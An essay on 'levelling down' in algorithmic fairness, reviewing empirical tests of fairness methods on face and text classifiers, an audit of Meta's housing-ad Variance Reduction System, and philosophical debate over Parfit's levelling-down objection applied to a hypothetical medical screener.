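Applicants can respond to incentives too. *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (2017) models workers who decide whether to invest in their skills, and firms that see only a worker's group and a noisy signal of that investment. Two groups with identical costs can end up in different positions. If firms expect less of one group, its members have less reason to invest, which can make the firms' expectation accurate.

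The proposed remedy is a group-fairness constraint on hiring in a temporary labour market, which workers pass through before they compete for permanent jobs. Firms in the permanent market can still hire as they like. In the model, under this constraint, the permanent market settles into a state in which both groups do equally well. This state Pareto-dominates the unequal outcomes that arise when firms ignore group membership or use it to predict ability, meaning that some people are better off and nobody is worse off.

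Fu and colleagues' main model can't produce such a gain, because it fixes the share of good applicants in each group. In an extension where equal opportunity raises the protected group's share to match the regular group's, they find that the bank still puts less effort into learning. That doesn't necessarily make the group worse off, since more of its members would now be able to repay a loan. The outcome depends on how strongly lenders and applicants each respond to the rule, which would have to be measured in real markets.

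## Measured cases in trained models and in advertising

Models of lenders and theorems about ideal classifiers show that a fairness rule can hurt every group, but not how often this happens. Researchers have looked for such losses in trained image and text classifiers, in standard fairness software and in Meta's advertising system. In some tests every group did worse, in others one group lost while another gained, and in a few every group did better.

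### Face classifiers

Zietlow and colleagues tested seven published fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of faces. They trained networks to recognise 13 attributes, such as smiling or wearing a hat, and compared the results for people whom CelebA's annotators had labelled as men or women.

The table gives percentages without and with each method, averaged over the 13 attributes. The "better group" is whichever sex had the higher rate for a given attribute. The starting figures differ because the methods build on three different ordinary classifiers.

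| Method | Accuracy, better group | Accuracy, worse group | Recall, better group | Recall, worse group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 93.7 → 93.4 | 89.5 → 89.1 | 72.3 → 67.4 | 57.1 → 59.7 |
| Domain-discriminative training | 93.7 → 93.7 | 89.5 → 89.4 | 72.3 → 70.1 | 57.1 → 55.1 |
| Domain-independent training | 93.7 → 93.0 | 89.5 → 88.9 | 72.3 → 75.6 | 57.1 → 66.1 |
| Adversarial training | 93.7 → 93.2 | 89.5 → 88.1 | 72.3 → 59.6 | 57.1 → 40.7 |
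| Synthetic images | 94.5 → 94.0 | 90.1 → 89.9 | 73.9 → 70.4 | 61.3 → 61.3 |
| Recall penalty | 94.5 → 94.4 | 90.1 → 87.9 | 73.9 → 56.1 | 61.3 → 52.3 |
| FairMixup | 93.9 → 90.4 | 91.4 → 86.4 | 80.9 → 47.9 | 72.9 → 44.3 |

Six of the seven methods lowered accuracy for both groups. The seventh, domain-discriminative training, lowered it for the worse group and raised it by 0.03 points for the better group. Many of these changes are small, and chance could explain some of them, because repeat runs of similar classifiers in the same paper often differ by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

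Recall changed much more. Most of the attributes are fairly uncommon, so a network can miss many people who have one and still be right about most photographs. Four of the methods clearly lowered recall for both groups. Adding synthetic images came close to levelling down in the strict sense, because recall fell by 3.5 points in the better group and hardly changed in the worse one. Weighting, which makes some training examples count for more than others, lowered recall by 4.9 points in the better group and raised it by 2.7 in the worse one. Domain-independent training, which gives each sex its own final layer on a shared network, raised recall by about 3 points in the better group and 9 in the worse one. Accuracy still fell slightly in both, presumably because false alarms increased.

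The recall penalty is a training method that penalises any difference between the average scores of men and women who have the attribute. It cut the recall gap from 12.5 points to 3.8, but recall fell in both groups. The network missed 18 more of every 100 true cases in the better group and 9 more in the worse one. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, so a paper that reported just accuracy and the recall gap, as many do, would give the impression of a large gain in fairness for a modest loss of accuracy.

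CelebA is only one dataset, and recognising hats is a low-stakes task. The stakes are higher in medical imaging. *OxEnsemble* (2025) cites a 2022 study in that field by Zhang and colleagues, which found that methods aimed at equal performance lowered it for all groups.

### Why the repairs failed in large networks

Zietlow and colleagues trace the losses to a difference between small models and large networks. They split each group's error on new data into three parts. Noise, $N$, comes from examples whose correct label is itself uncertain. Bias, $B$, is systematic error, for example because a model is too simple to fit the data. Variance, $V$, is the extra error that a model makes because it learned from one particular sample. The gap between the error rates of groups A and B is then

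$$|(N_A+B_A+V_A)-(N_B+B_B+V_B)|$$

In a small model, most errors come from noise and bias, which also cause errors on the training data. A developer who balances the groups' errors on that data can expect a similar balance on new people.

A large network can fit its training photographs almost perfectly, so its bias is close to zero. Noise drops out as well, because CelebA has only one label per photograph and the calculation treats that label as correct. What remains is approximately

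$$|V_A - V_B|$$

This gap exists only on photographs that the network hasn't seen. Suppose a network recognises every smile in its training photographs, but on new ones finds 74% of the smiles in one group and 61% in the other. Recall on the training photographs is already 100% for both groups, so a rule that equalises it there does nothing to reduce the 13-point gap on new photographs.

Most of the methods still narrowed the gap on new photographs. The proposed explanation is that the networks got worse overall. A classifier that guesses at random has no gap between groups, so almost anything that makes a network worse can narrow it. For instance, a fairness penalty may add noise to training, and synthetic images may be misleading. Zietlow and colleagues' experiments don't establish which of these happened with which method.

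Their analysis covers criteria that a perfect classifier satisfies, such as equal opportunity and equalised odds. Demographic parity is not one of these, because a network that makes no mistakes on its training data can still select groups at different rates in that data. A constraint can then correct the difference.

### Higher accuracy with a wider gap

If the problem is how networks handle new photographs, more varied training data should help. Zietlow and colleagues used an image generator to blend photographs that shared a label, then added the blended images to the training data. They tried this on 32 attributes with 10,000 real training photographs.

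| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy, worse group | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added images | 89.41% | 85.68% | 23.18 points |
| Added images for everyone | 89.58% | 85.91% | 24.65 points |
| Added images aimed at the worse group | 89.57% | 85.93% | 25.00 points |

A developer who chose by the recall gap would have rejected both versions, although both were more accurate for the worse group.

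Rejecting them wouldn't necessarily have been a mistake, because the gains in accuracy were only about a quarter of a point. In the main test on 13 attributes, the same technique lowered the worse group's recall from 61.3% to 58.3%, or to 59.8% in the targeted version. If the classifier were used to detect an illness, a slight rise in accuracy would hardly make up for missing more ill people. The wider gap may have reflected a loss that didn't show up in the accuracy figures.

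The targeted version did better when the researchers split both men and women by whether they had the attribute, making four groups. Accuracy among people who have an attribute is recall, so the network could no longer do well for a group by overlooking the people who have the attribute. With 160,000 training photographs, accuracy in the worst-served of the four groups rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the recall gap narrowed from 22 points to 12. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. Fairness researchers usually expect this trade-off, in which the worst-served people gain and others lose.

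### Fairness toolkits and missing group rates

Tests of two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, also produced trade-offs and not losses for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from the toolkits' own guides. (Chris Russell is an author of both this paper and the CelebA study, so they do not come from independent teams.)

The Fairlearn experiment used decision trees trained on the Adult income data. It had three runs, one each to equalise selection rates, recall and the true negative rate, which is the share of negative cases classified correctly. The trees' maximum depth was raised from four levels to ten so that they could treat men and women differently. In each run, the group with the lower rate gained and the group with the higher rate lost. Men lost in the runs for selection rates and recall, and women lost in the run for the true negative rate.

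In the AI Fairness 360 example that reweights the training data, women gained and men lost. Some of the toolkit's other examples failed to improve fairness even on their training data.

Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that a fall in one group's rate isn't enough to show levelling down, because the other group's gain may have depended on that fall.

Their complaint about reporting applies either way. Researchers usually condense the groups' rates into a single difference, and readers can't work out from it who gained and who lost. The levelled-down and levelled-up screeners would look like this in a typical report:

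| | Recall gap | Overall accuracy | Ill people found (usually left out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screener | 20 points | 89% | 160 |
| Levelled-down screener | 0 | 88% | 140 |
| Levelled-up screener | 0 | 85.5% | 180 |

The levelled-down screener looks better in the first two columns, and only the third shows its harm. Reporting recall for each group would be enough to reveal that harm.

### Groups defined by several traits

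A report that gives only the gap leaves out even more when there are more than two groups. Maheshwari and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise smiles in CelebA, and defined groups by combining annotators' judgements of sex, youth, attractiveness and pale skin. They also used 8,502 written responses to predict whether the writer was anxious, with groups that combined gender, race, age and income. The table shows the lowest and highest group false-alarm rates, averaged over five runs.

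| Method | Smiles, lowest | Smiles, highest | Anxiety, lowest | Anxiety, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 8% | 36% | 27% | 50% |
| Adversarial training | 7% | 32% | 28% | 53% |
| FairGrad | 14% | 39% | 33% | 59% |
| INLP | 9% | 34% | 27% | 49% |
| Fair MixUp | 8% | 37% | 30% | 61% |

FairGrad, which adjusts the weight of each group during training, had worse results for both the best-off and worst-off groups in both tests. In the smile test it still narrowed the gap between them from 28 points to 25, so it would count as an improvement in fairness. Adversarial training improved results for both the best-off and worst-off groups in the smile test but not in the anxiety test. INLP, which removes information about group membership from the data, had little effect on the results. Many of the smaller differences are within the normal variation between runs.

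Maheshwari and colleagues count a loss at either end as levelling down, so they find it in three of the four methods in each test. Under a stricter definition, which requires the gap to narrow while both ends get worse, FairGrad's result on smiles is the only one of the eight that counts. INLP raised the lowest rate in the smile test by 1 point but cut the highest by 2, which is a trade-off. In the anxiety test, the three methods that did worse at both ends also widened the gap, so they failed even as fairness methods.

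The methods helped more when there were fewer groups. With groups defined by a single trait in CelebA, every method did better than the ordinary classifier for the worst-served group, by up to 26 points. With four traits, only adversarial training did better, by 3 points. Each additional trait leaves fewer training examples per group.

The single-trait result seems to conflict with the finding that established methods lowered accuracy for the worse-served sex on the same photographs. The type of model may explain the difference. Zietlow and colleagues trained large networks, while Maheshwari and colleagues trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed image network, and that classifier probably couldn't fit the photographs perfectly. Constraints on training data can work when a model can't fit the data perfectly. The two teams also measured different things, and in this comparison Maheshwari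 and colleagues tuned each method to do well for the worst-served group.

They propose an index that would expose levelling down. If $e_{\text{worst}}$ and $e_{\text{best}}$ are the error rates of the worst-served and best-served groups, the index is

$$\alpha\, e_{\text{worst}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{e_{\text{best}}}{e_{\text{worst}}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and a lower score is supposed to mean a fairer classifier. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, FairGrad's score in the smile test is 0.40, against 0.31 for the ordinary classifier, so the index does detect a loss that the gap conceals.

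However, the fraction in the second term is largest when the groups have equal error rates. If two groups both had a false-alarm rate of 10%, the index would be 0.55, but if one had 20% and the other 5%, it would be 0.225. By this index, the second classifier would be much fairer, although it is less equal and its worse-served group has twice the false-alarm rate of either group under the first. The group rates are therefore a better guide than the index.

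### How Meta's settlement measures fairness

The most detailed evidence from a system in use comes from advertising. In 2022 Meta settled a case in which the US Justice Department accused it of discrimination in housing adverts. Meta made no admission in the settlement but agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which changes who sees an advert while it is running.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* describes how the settlement measures compliance. The unit is the impression, meaning one display of an advert to one user. For the people whom an advertiser targets, Meta calculates each group's share of all the adverts they saw in the previous 30 days. This is the group's expected share. Meta then compares it with the group's actual share of impressions for the advert in question:

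$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{groups}} |\text{expected share} - \text{actual share}|$$

If men and women should each receive 50% of an advert's impressions but men receive 40% and women 60%, the variance is 10%. Among housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% must have a variance of no more than 10% by gender, and 81% must meet that limit by estimated race. To reach these targets, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids in the automatic auctions that determine which advert a user sees.

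The formula contains only shares, so it doesn't depend on the total number of impressions. Suppose an advert has appeared 700 times to women and 300 times to men, and the expected shares for women and men are equal. The variance is 20%. Meta could reduce it to zero by adding 400 impressions for men or by cutting women's impressions to 300. Both would satisfy the settlement, but the second would take 400 impressions from women without giving men any.

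The rules also measure variance by impressions, so an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has zero variance. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide based on the audit, therefore recommends counting the people an advert reaches instead.

The rules also give every advert the same weight, however many people see it, so Meta could meet the race target while leaving out the largest 19% of adverts. In a sample of about 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. The audit claims only that the settlement would allow Meta to exploit either weakness, not that Meta does so.

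### What happened to cost and reach

The auditors tested the system by running identical adverts in pairs and labelling one of each pair as a housing advert, which switches the system on. Meta can reject housing adverts that lack the label, so the auditors instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each advert ran for a day on a budget of $20, and its audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by race and gender. The auditors tested each of the six adverts three times for race and three times for gender, making 36 pairs.

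The system worked by the settlement's measure. In all 18 tests for race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The auditors didn't know the expected shares, so they estimated them from the adverts that the system had adjusted. This weakens the evidence, because it assumes that the system works as intended.

The results for reach and cost don't depend on that assumption. With the system on, the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. Because the budget was fixed, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average.

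A fall in the average doesn't show which groups lost, so the auditors compared groups for the hair product advert, which they expected Meta to show mainly to Black women. Both groups lost in four of the six comparisons, one between Black and white users and three between men and women. In a fifth, one group lost heavily and the other gained much less than the first had lost. Six one-day comparisons of a single advert are a small sample, and the paired adverts ran on separate audiences, where they may have faced different competition. The auditors also corrected their original figures for men, but say the correction doesn't affect their conclusions.

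Balancing the audience doesn't have to reduce reach this much. The auditors also divided the $20 into four campaigns of $5 each, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the large majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did. The auditors don't offer it as a complete solution, since equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions and many advertisers don't know their audience's race or gender. But Meta already estimates these traits, so it could divide the budget for them.

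Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, where it seems to have much less effect. The auditors ran the hair product advert under each label. Black users made up 60–65% of its audience without the system, 55–60% when the label was jobs or credit, and 43–44% when it was housing. For jobs and credit, the variance stayed above the 10% limit that applies to housing.

*An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), Meta's public account, predates the audit and describes a system that brings the audience that sees an advert closer to the audience eligible to see it. Austin, who was Meta's vice president of civil rights, also reports that an independent reviewer twice confirmed in 2023 that Meta was meeting the agreed targets. The reviewer, Guidehouse, confirmed this again for May to August 2024.

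The audit also found that variance had fallen, which is consistent with those findings. Guidehouse recalculates variance from summary data that Meta provides, and those data don't include costs. The Justice Department said that court oversight of the same targets would continue until June 27, 2026. But Meta could have met those targets in every reporting period while its system showed housing adverts to fewer people in every group.

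## The levelling-down objection and the replies to it

If Meta's housing adverts reached fewer men and fewer women, but in more equal numbers, someone who values equality might say the result was good in at least one way. Many philosophers think even this claim is absurd. Derek Parfit named their argument the levelling-down objection in a 1991 lecture, published as *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995).

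### Parfit's objection

Parfit distinguishes two reasons for wanting equality. Telic egalitarians believe that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others, so equality makes an outcome better. Deontic egalitarians believe that we should often aim for equality for some other moral reason, such as people's right to equal shares. They object to inequality when it results from wrongful treatment, but see no injustice if nobody could have prevented it.

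Telic and deontic egalitarians can judge Parfit's Divided World differently. In this example, two halves of humanity don't know about each other, perhaps because nobody has crossed the Atlantic yet. In one version, half the people have a well-being level of 100 and half have 200. In the other, everyone has 140. A telic egalitarian can prefer the second version although its average is lower. A deontic egalitarian can't count the first version's inequality against it, since neither half has wronged the other.

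The levelling-down objection is aimed at the telic view, which holds that inequality is bad in itself. If that is true, removing inequality must be an improvement in one respect, whatever the method. One way to reduce the inequality between sighted and blind people would be to transplant single eyes from the sighted to the blind. Parfit is inclined to accept this in an imaginary world where everyone is born with a twin and one twin is always blind. But we could also make people equal by removing the eyes of the sighted and giving them to nobody. Telic egalitarians needn't recommend that, because they can value sight as well as equality. But they do have to say it would make things better in one way, which many people find impossible to believe.

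Telic egalitarians can accept that blinding people would be wrong and still face the objection, because Parfit also considers natural disasters, where nobody acts wrongly. If an earthquake destroyed everything that made some people richer than others, and helped no one, a telic egalitarian would still have to say that the outcome was in one way better.

The levelled-down screener has the same structure. Withdrawing 20 correct flags takes 400 benefit points from group A and gives group B nothing, but it closes the gap. On the telic view, the levelled-down screener is therefore better than the original in one respect. Parfit thinks the objection has great force but is not decisive.

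### The premise behind the objection

Larry Temkin is a telic egalitarian who accepts the implication about blindness. He argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that the objection gets much of its force from a rarely stated premise, which he calls the Slogan. According to the Slogan, one situation can't be better or worse than another in any respect if it isn't better or worse for anyone in any respect. If the Slogan is true, equality that benefits nobody can't be good in any way, and the telic view is false.

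Temkin gives two main counterexamples. In the first, adapted from Parfit, a generation can use up natural resources and have children now, or conserve them and have children a few years later. Depletion is better for the parents, but their children will have poorer lives than the children born under conservation would have had. But those would be different children, because they would be conceived later. The children born under depletion can't complain that conservation would have been better for them, since under conservation they would never have existed. Depletion is therefore worse for nobody, yet most people think it is the worse policy.

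The second counterexample compares two afterlives. In the first, saints and sinners each fare as well as they deserve. In the second, nobody is worse off, but the sinners fare better than the saints. Many people would say the second afterlife is worse in one respect, because it is less just, even though it isn't worse for anyone.

John Broome, who treats fairness as purely comparative, replies that the second afterlife is worse for the saints, because suffering an injustice is bad for you. Temkin answers by imagining an afterlife with only sinners, who live better than even saints would deserve. If that is unjust, the injustice can hardly be bad for the sinners. Broome accepts this but denies that there is any injustice, since he thinks desert only determines how people should fare relative to one another. Temkin thinks desert also determines how well people should fare in absolute terms.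 Otherwise, he argues, a world where everyone is wretched would be as just as one where decent people live well and vicious people live badly.

Other philosophers defend the objection. Ramsay (2005), in *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan*, argues that the Slogan is plausible. Temkin thinks it would rule out the value of freedom, rights and virtue, but Ramsay replies that these can all be explained by how people are affected, while equality of outcome can't. Doran (2001), in *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism*, argues that the objection is best understood as resting on a different premise, so it could survive even if Temkin were right about the Slogan. Parfit thinks that the Slogan has less force than the objection and so can't strengthen it. He finds it hard to see anything good in blinding the sighted, and that judgment doesn't have to come from a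 general theory about what can be good.

Temkin's reply therefore shows only that someone who believes in impersonal values, such as punishing the guilty even when this helps nobody, can't reject the value of equality merely because it sometimes helps nobody. It doesn't show that equality is such a value. The reply is also hard to use in practice. A health authority that adopted the levelled-down screener would have to tell patients in A that the change was an improvement in one respect, and admit to patients in B that it wasn't an improvement for them.

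### Better in one respect but worse overall

Temkin's second reply doesn't depend on the Slogan. Equality is one value among several, so a change can be better in one respect and much worse overall. Asked whether he would blind everyone, he answers, "No. Equality is not all that matters." He adds that pursuing justice, freedom or happiness exclusively would also have terrible implications.

We can write a simple version of this view for two groups of equal size. If $a$ and $b$ are their levels of well-being, and $w$ is the weight given to equality, then

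$$\text{overall value} = a + b - w\,|a-b|$$

Lowering the better-off group by 1 point loses 1 point of well-being and gains $w$ points of equality, so if $w$ is below 1, levelling down is never an overall improvement. Parfit calls people with this kind of view "moderate" egalitarians, as opposed to "strong" egalitarians, who think greater inequality can make an outcome worse overall even when it is worse for nobody.

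One might suspect that the moderate view gives equality so little weight that it never makes a difference. Parfit shows why that doesn't follow. Moderates can think it better for half the people to be at 100 and half at 200 than for everyone to be at 100, but worse for half to be at 70 and half at 200, although the total is still higher than if everyone were at 100. A weight of 0.6 gives exactly these verdicts: 240 for the first unequal outcome and 192 for the second, compared with 200 for everyone at 100. It gives the following results for the screeners:

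| | Points for A | Points for B | Total | Gap | Total minus 0.6 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,530 | 1,130 | 2,660 | 400 | 2,420 |
| Levelled-down | 1,130 | 1,130 | 2,260 | 0 | 2,260 |
| Levelled-up | 1,530 | 1,260 | 2,790 | 270 | 2,628 |

A strong egalitarian with a weight of 1.5 would prefer the levelled-down screener (2,260) to the original (2,060), but would prefer the levelled-up screener (2,385) to both. The levelled-down screener beats the levelled-up one only if the weight is above about 1.96, where closing the gap by a point matters about twice as much as a point of well-being.

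The pluralist reply answers the charge that egalitarians want to blind people well enough, but it doesn't answer the original objection, which was about whether levelling down makes an outcome better in one respect. Parfit (2012) insists on this point, arguing that we should reject a moral theory that makes implausible claims about which facts can make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are acceptable.

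The reply also limits how much equality can matter. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that the objection still reduces the possible weight of inequality to a minimum if inequality is measured by adding up each person's complaints against everyone who is better off. Suppose that one person in a population of 1,000 gains 1 point of well-being and nobody else is affected. Total well-being rises by 1 point, but 999 people now have a complaint of 1 point each. For the change not to make the outcome worse overall, a point of complaint can count for at most 1/999 of a point of well-being. At that weight, a gap of 100 points in a world of only two people would count for about a tenth of a point.

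An egalitarian could choose a different measure or let the weight vary with population size. But O'Brien (2018), in *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection*, argues that the difficulty is more general because four claims can't all be true: (1) levelling down is impermissible, (2) the right act is the one with the best outcome, with equality as one of several goods, (3) inequality matters more than trivially, and (4) the most plausible measures of its badness are correct. O'Brien would give up the second claim. If outcomes don't determine which act is right, levelling down can be wrong even if it increases equality.

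### Changing the principle of equality

Christiano and Braynen (2008) argue in *Inequality, injustice and levelling down* that egalitarians have conceded too much, because a properly stated principle of equality never favours levelling down, even in one respect. For any situation, they take the distribution with the highest average well-being and imagine sharing all its benefits equally. Other distributions are less just the further they are from this ideal.

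Among the original, levelled-down and levelled-up screeners, the levelled-up one has the highest total, 2,790 points, so the ideal is 1,395 for each group. Under the original screener, B falls short by 265 points and A doesn't fall short. Under the levelled-down screener, both groups fall short by 265. If we measure injustice by adding up shortfalls, levelling down doubles it.

The ideal may be out of reach, as it is here, because no screener can transfer benefit points from A to B. That isn't a serious problem for a standard used to compare outcomes, but how we measure distance from the ideal matters more. Suppose the ideal is 100 points for each group, and compare an outcome of 120 and 50 with one of 150 and 50. The second is better for one group and worse for neither. Yet if we add up all differences from the ideal, including those above it, the second is further away (100 points against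 70). Christiano and Braynen say that their rule makes any outcome that is better for some and worse for none less unjust, so their rule can't measure distance this way.

A critic can object that a rule chosen to have this property is no longer only about equality. Before he states his objection, Parfit makes the underlying point that if people could be equally well off or equally badly off, the second would clearly be worse, but the reason couldn't be an egalitarian one. Christiano and Braynen would reply that he means what they call a "purely structural" conception of equality, in which only the pattern matters, whereas people who fight for equality usually want everyone to have something good. Their account fits that motive well, but anyone who uses it has to know the best available total, which may be harder to find out than whether two rates are equal.

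The standard group-fairness criteria are purely structural in this sense, so Christiano and Braynen's argument may defend the principle of equality against the objection without defending any of the criteria.

Brown (2003), in *Giving Up Levelling Down*, points out that the objection depends on the claim that levelling down isn't better "in any respect", but its supporters haven't explained what a respect is. Many of them hold what Parfit calls the priority view, that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. They think this view allows them to help the worst off without seeing anything good in levelling down. Brown proposes an analysis of "better in a respect" and argues that, on this analysis, their view is just as vulnerable to the objection.

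The Divided World suggests how this could happen. Someone who gives priority to the worse off can prefer everyone at 140 to half at 100 and half at 200, although the total is smaller. Something other than the total must count in favour of the equal outcome. If we call it a better distribution, then levelling down may improve the distribution too. A defender of priority would say that only benefits to particular people count, weighted by how badly off those people are, and that the distribution doesn't count separately. Brown challenges the defender to explain why only these weighted benefits should count.

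Brown's argument is useful against someone who rejects equality in favour of priority only because of this objection. But showing that priority faces the same objection doesn't answer it, and someone who still finds nothing good in the levelled-down screener could decide that both theories are wrong.

### The deontic reading of equal error rates

These replies matter for classifiers because many researchers derive the fairness criteria from egalitarian ideas. *Egalitarian Machine Learning* (Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, 2023) evaluates several fairness measures as attempts to express such ideas mathematically, and treats "fairness" as a placeholder for a variety of them. Whether the objection applies to a criterion then depends on which idea the criterion expresses.

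Critics of criteria such as equal error rates complain that a developer may be able to meet them only by choosing an algorithm that hurts some groups and helps none, compared with another that was available. The philosopher Sune Holm recognises this as a form of the levelling-down objection. He interprets the criteria as deontic, and argues that this interpretation gives their supporters a response. They can believe that whoever distributes the classifications owes something to the people in each group, without believing that a gap in recall is bad in itself.

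The interpretation suits classifiers because a health authority decides how a screener will treat A and B and can be held responsible for that decision, whereas nobody distributes eyesight. The interpretation also explains why researchers worry about a gap within a screening programme but not about one between two unrelated programmes in different countries, though both gaps would be bad on the telic view.

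Parfit's objection does not apply to deontic egalitarians, because it concerns what makes outcomes better and they take no position on that. Parfit describes a version of deontic egalitarianism on which the worse off have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down to theirs. On this version, B has a claim to the levelled-up screener if it is available, but nobody has a claim to the levelled-down one.

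That position is sensible, but it isn't what the equation for equal opportunity requires, since the levelled-down and levelled-up screeners both satisfy the equation. An authority that had to satisfy it and could not raise recall in B would have to lower recall in A. If supporters of the criterion say that the authority shouldn't do so, the criterion needs an exception. If they say that it should, because equal treatment is a duty even when it helps nobody, they don't have to claim that levelling down improves the outcome, but they do have to claim that it is obligatory, which seems worse. The deontic reading therefore defends the moral idea behind equal error rates better than it defends a rule that enforces them without exception.

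It may also leave supporters unable to object to some unequal results. Parfit notes that some people aim for equal shares only to avoid favouritism. If they honestly try to distribute something equally and fail, they have no reason to correct the result. Suppose the authority collected equally good data on A and B, and recall is lower in B because the illness is harder to detect there. On this version of the deontic view, B's patients have no complaint about unequal treatment, even if a lower threshold would detect the illness in 20 more of them. A deontic egalitarian who thinks they do must hold that the result matters as well as the procedure.

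Holm has also argued that requiring equal error rates applies Broome's principle of fairness. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that the principle would require equal chances for actual individuals, which equal error rates don't guarantee. A screener can have 70% recall in both A and B and still be certain to find seven tenths of the ill people in B and certain to miss the rest. If the duty is owed to individuals, the group rates are at best indirect evidence that the authority has fulfilled it.

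Thomsen, of the Danish National Centre for Ethics, draws a more radical conclusion about indirect discrimination by algorithms. Thomsen argues that three prominent accounts of fairness all face powerful levelling-down objections, and that such discrimination is bad because of the harm it causes. On this view, the levelled-down screener has nothing in its favour. But the view depends on a baseline for harm, so the disagreements about baselines apply to it too.

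### When enforcing a criterion is justified

Even if a criterion expresses something that people are owed, it doesn't follow that a developer should enforce it. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, connect this to the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that fairness metrics are particularly prone to this, and that a developer who turns one into a constraint assumes that it is an exception.

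Weerts and colleagues first ask when a metric describes a fair distribution. That depends on what caused the inequality and on people's moral claims to receive a benefit or avoid a burden. They build on an earlier framework that separates a person's innate potential, the characteristics the person develops, the data meant to measure those characteristics, and the model's prediction. In hiring, these might be the potential to learn a job, knowledge of the job, years of experience, and a predicted appraisal score.

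Inequality can enter at any point, and the data alone don't show where. If clerks give men more time than women to repay a loan, more women will have late payments on their records even if they are just as reliable. Similarly, doctors may underdiagnose a disease in one group. Suppose 125 people in B were ill but doctors had diagnosed only 100. A screener that found 90 of these 100 and none of the others would have a recorded recall of 90%, the same as in A, but a true recall of 72%. Enforcing equal recall on the recorded data would not help the 25 people doctors had not diagnosed.

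Enforcing even a suitable metric can cause harm. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a model that selects patients for preventive treatment against a deadly disease. The treatment has severe side effects, so it benefits patients who would have become ill and harms those who wouldn't. They examine Hardt and colleagues' method, which adjusts a finished model's decisions, and conclude that such interventions can hurt the people they were meant to protect.

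The screening example shows one way this can occur. The levelled-up screener finds 20 more ill people in B and causes 90 more false alarms. With a penalty of 3 points for each false alarm, B gains 130 points. If false alarms led to a treatment with serious side effects and the penalty were 6 points, B would lose 140. Recall would be equal in both cases. The change would be justified if it gave B's members something they have a claim to and the harm it caused were worth accepting, and equal recall is not evidence of either.

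This argument is less abstract than the dispute between Parfit and Temkin, and it supports a clearer verdict on the levelled-down screener. An ill member of B has a claim to have their illness detected. Withdrawing flags from ill members of A does nothing to meet that claim, and it disregards their own claim to detection.

### Levelling down as a means

None of this rules out levelling down as a way to achieve something else, because equality can have good effects whether or not it is good in itself. Parfit mentions that inequality can cause conflict or envy, or put some people in the power of others. Mittelstadt and colleagues, who are generally critical of levelling down, identify three situations in which it may be justified.

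One is competition for scarce goods. When employers can interview only a fixed number of applicants, one applicant's advantage hurts the others, and removing it helps them. Competition can also make a good positional, so that its value to you depends on how much of it other people have. An expensive course for an entrance exam, for example, is worth less when every candidate has taken it. *Priority and Position* points out that with positional goods, benefiting the worse off requires making the better off worse off. Even someone who cares only about the worse off can therefore support what looks like levelling down, though strictly it isn't, since somebody gains.

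Medical screening, by contrast, isn't rivalrous. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of cancer screening, where finding one patient's cancer doesn't prevent doctors from finding another's. A diagnosis isn't positional either, because treatment works no better for an ill person in B when the programme has missed someone in A.

Treatment could still be scarce. Suppose hospitals can treat only 120 people and choose them by lottery from everyone the programme finds. The original screener finds 160 people, and on average 67.5 places go to A and 52.5 to B. The levelled-down screener finds 140, and each group gets 60 places on average, so 7.5 places move from A to B. That would be an argument for withdrawing flags in A, but hospitals could achieve the same split by reserving 60 places for each group. Then the ill people in A who missed out on a place would at least know that they were ill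 and could look for treatment elsewhere.

A second justification applies to unjustified, entrenched privilege. If one group uses its advantages to stop others from catching up, taking those advantages away may be the only way to make progress, even if nobody benefits at first. Whether this applies here depends on why A has higher recall. If A's members control the budget and have always spent it on data about themselves, that control is a privilege worth attacking. But being diagnosed gives the 20 ill people who lose their flags no power over B. Sharing the budget, or giving B's members a vote on it, would address the privilege directly.

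In a related argument, Wolff (2000) claims in *Levelling Down* that when an inequality has a symbolic meaning, it can be right to level down even though the worst off gain nothing. A separate entrance for one group is a plausible example, since closing it might be right even if the other entrance became no more pleasant to use. A gap in recall could also express contempt if everyone knew that the authority had neglected B. But withdrawing flags from A would hardly express respect for B, and the closing of the swimming pools in *Palmer v. Thompson* shows that taking something from everyone can itself be an insult.

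The third justification is pressure for reform. When Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences in 2004, different-sex couples temporarily lost a right that same-sex couples didn't have. Mittelstadt and colleagues, drawing on Brake, treat this as a form of civil action. It gave people who had been comfortable with the old rule a reason to care about changing it. The loss was also public and tied to an upcoming court decision.

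A levelled-down screener could in theory produce a net gain in the same way. Suppose that withdrawing the 20 flags for one year lost 400 points but persuaded A's members to fund better data. If the programme could then find 20 more ill people in B every year without any extra false alarms, B would gain 400 points a year. The withdrawal would gain more points than it lost if, on average, it brought the reform forward by more than a year.

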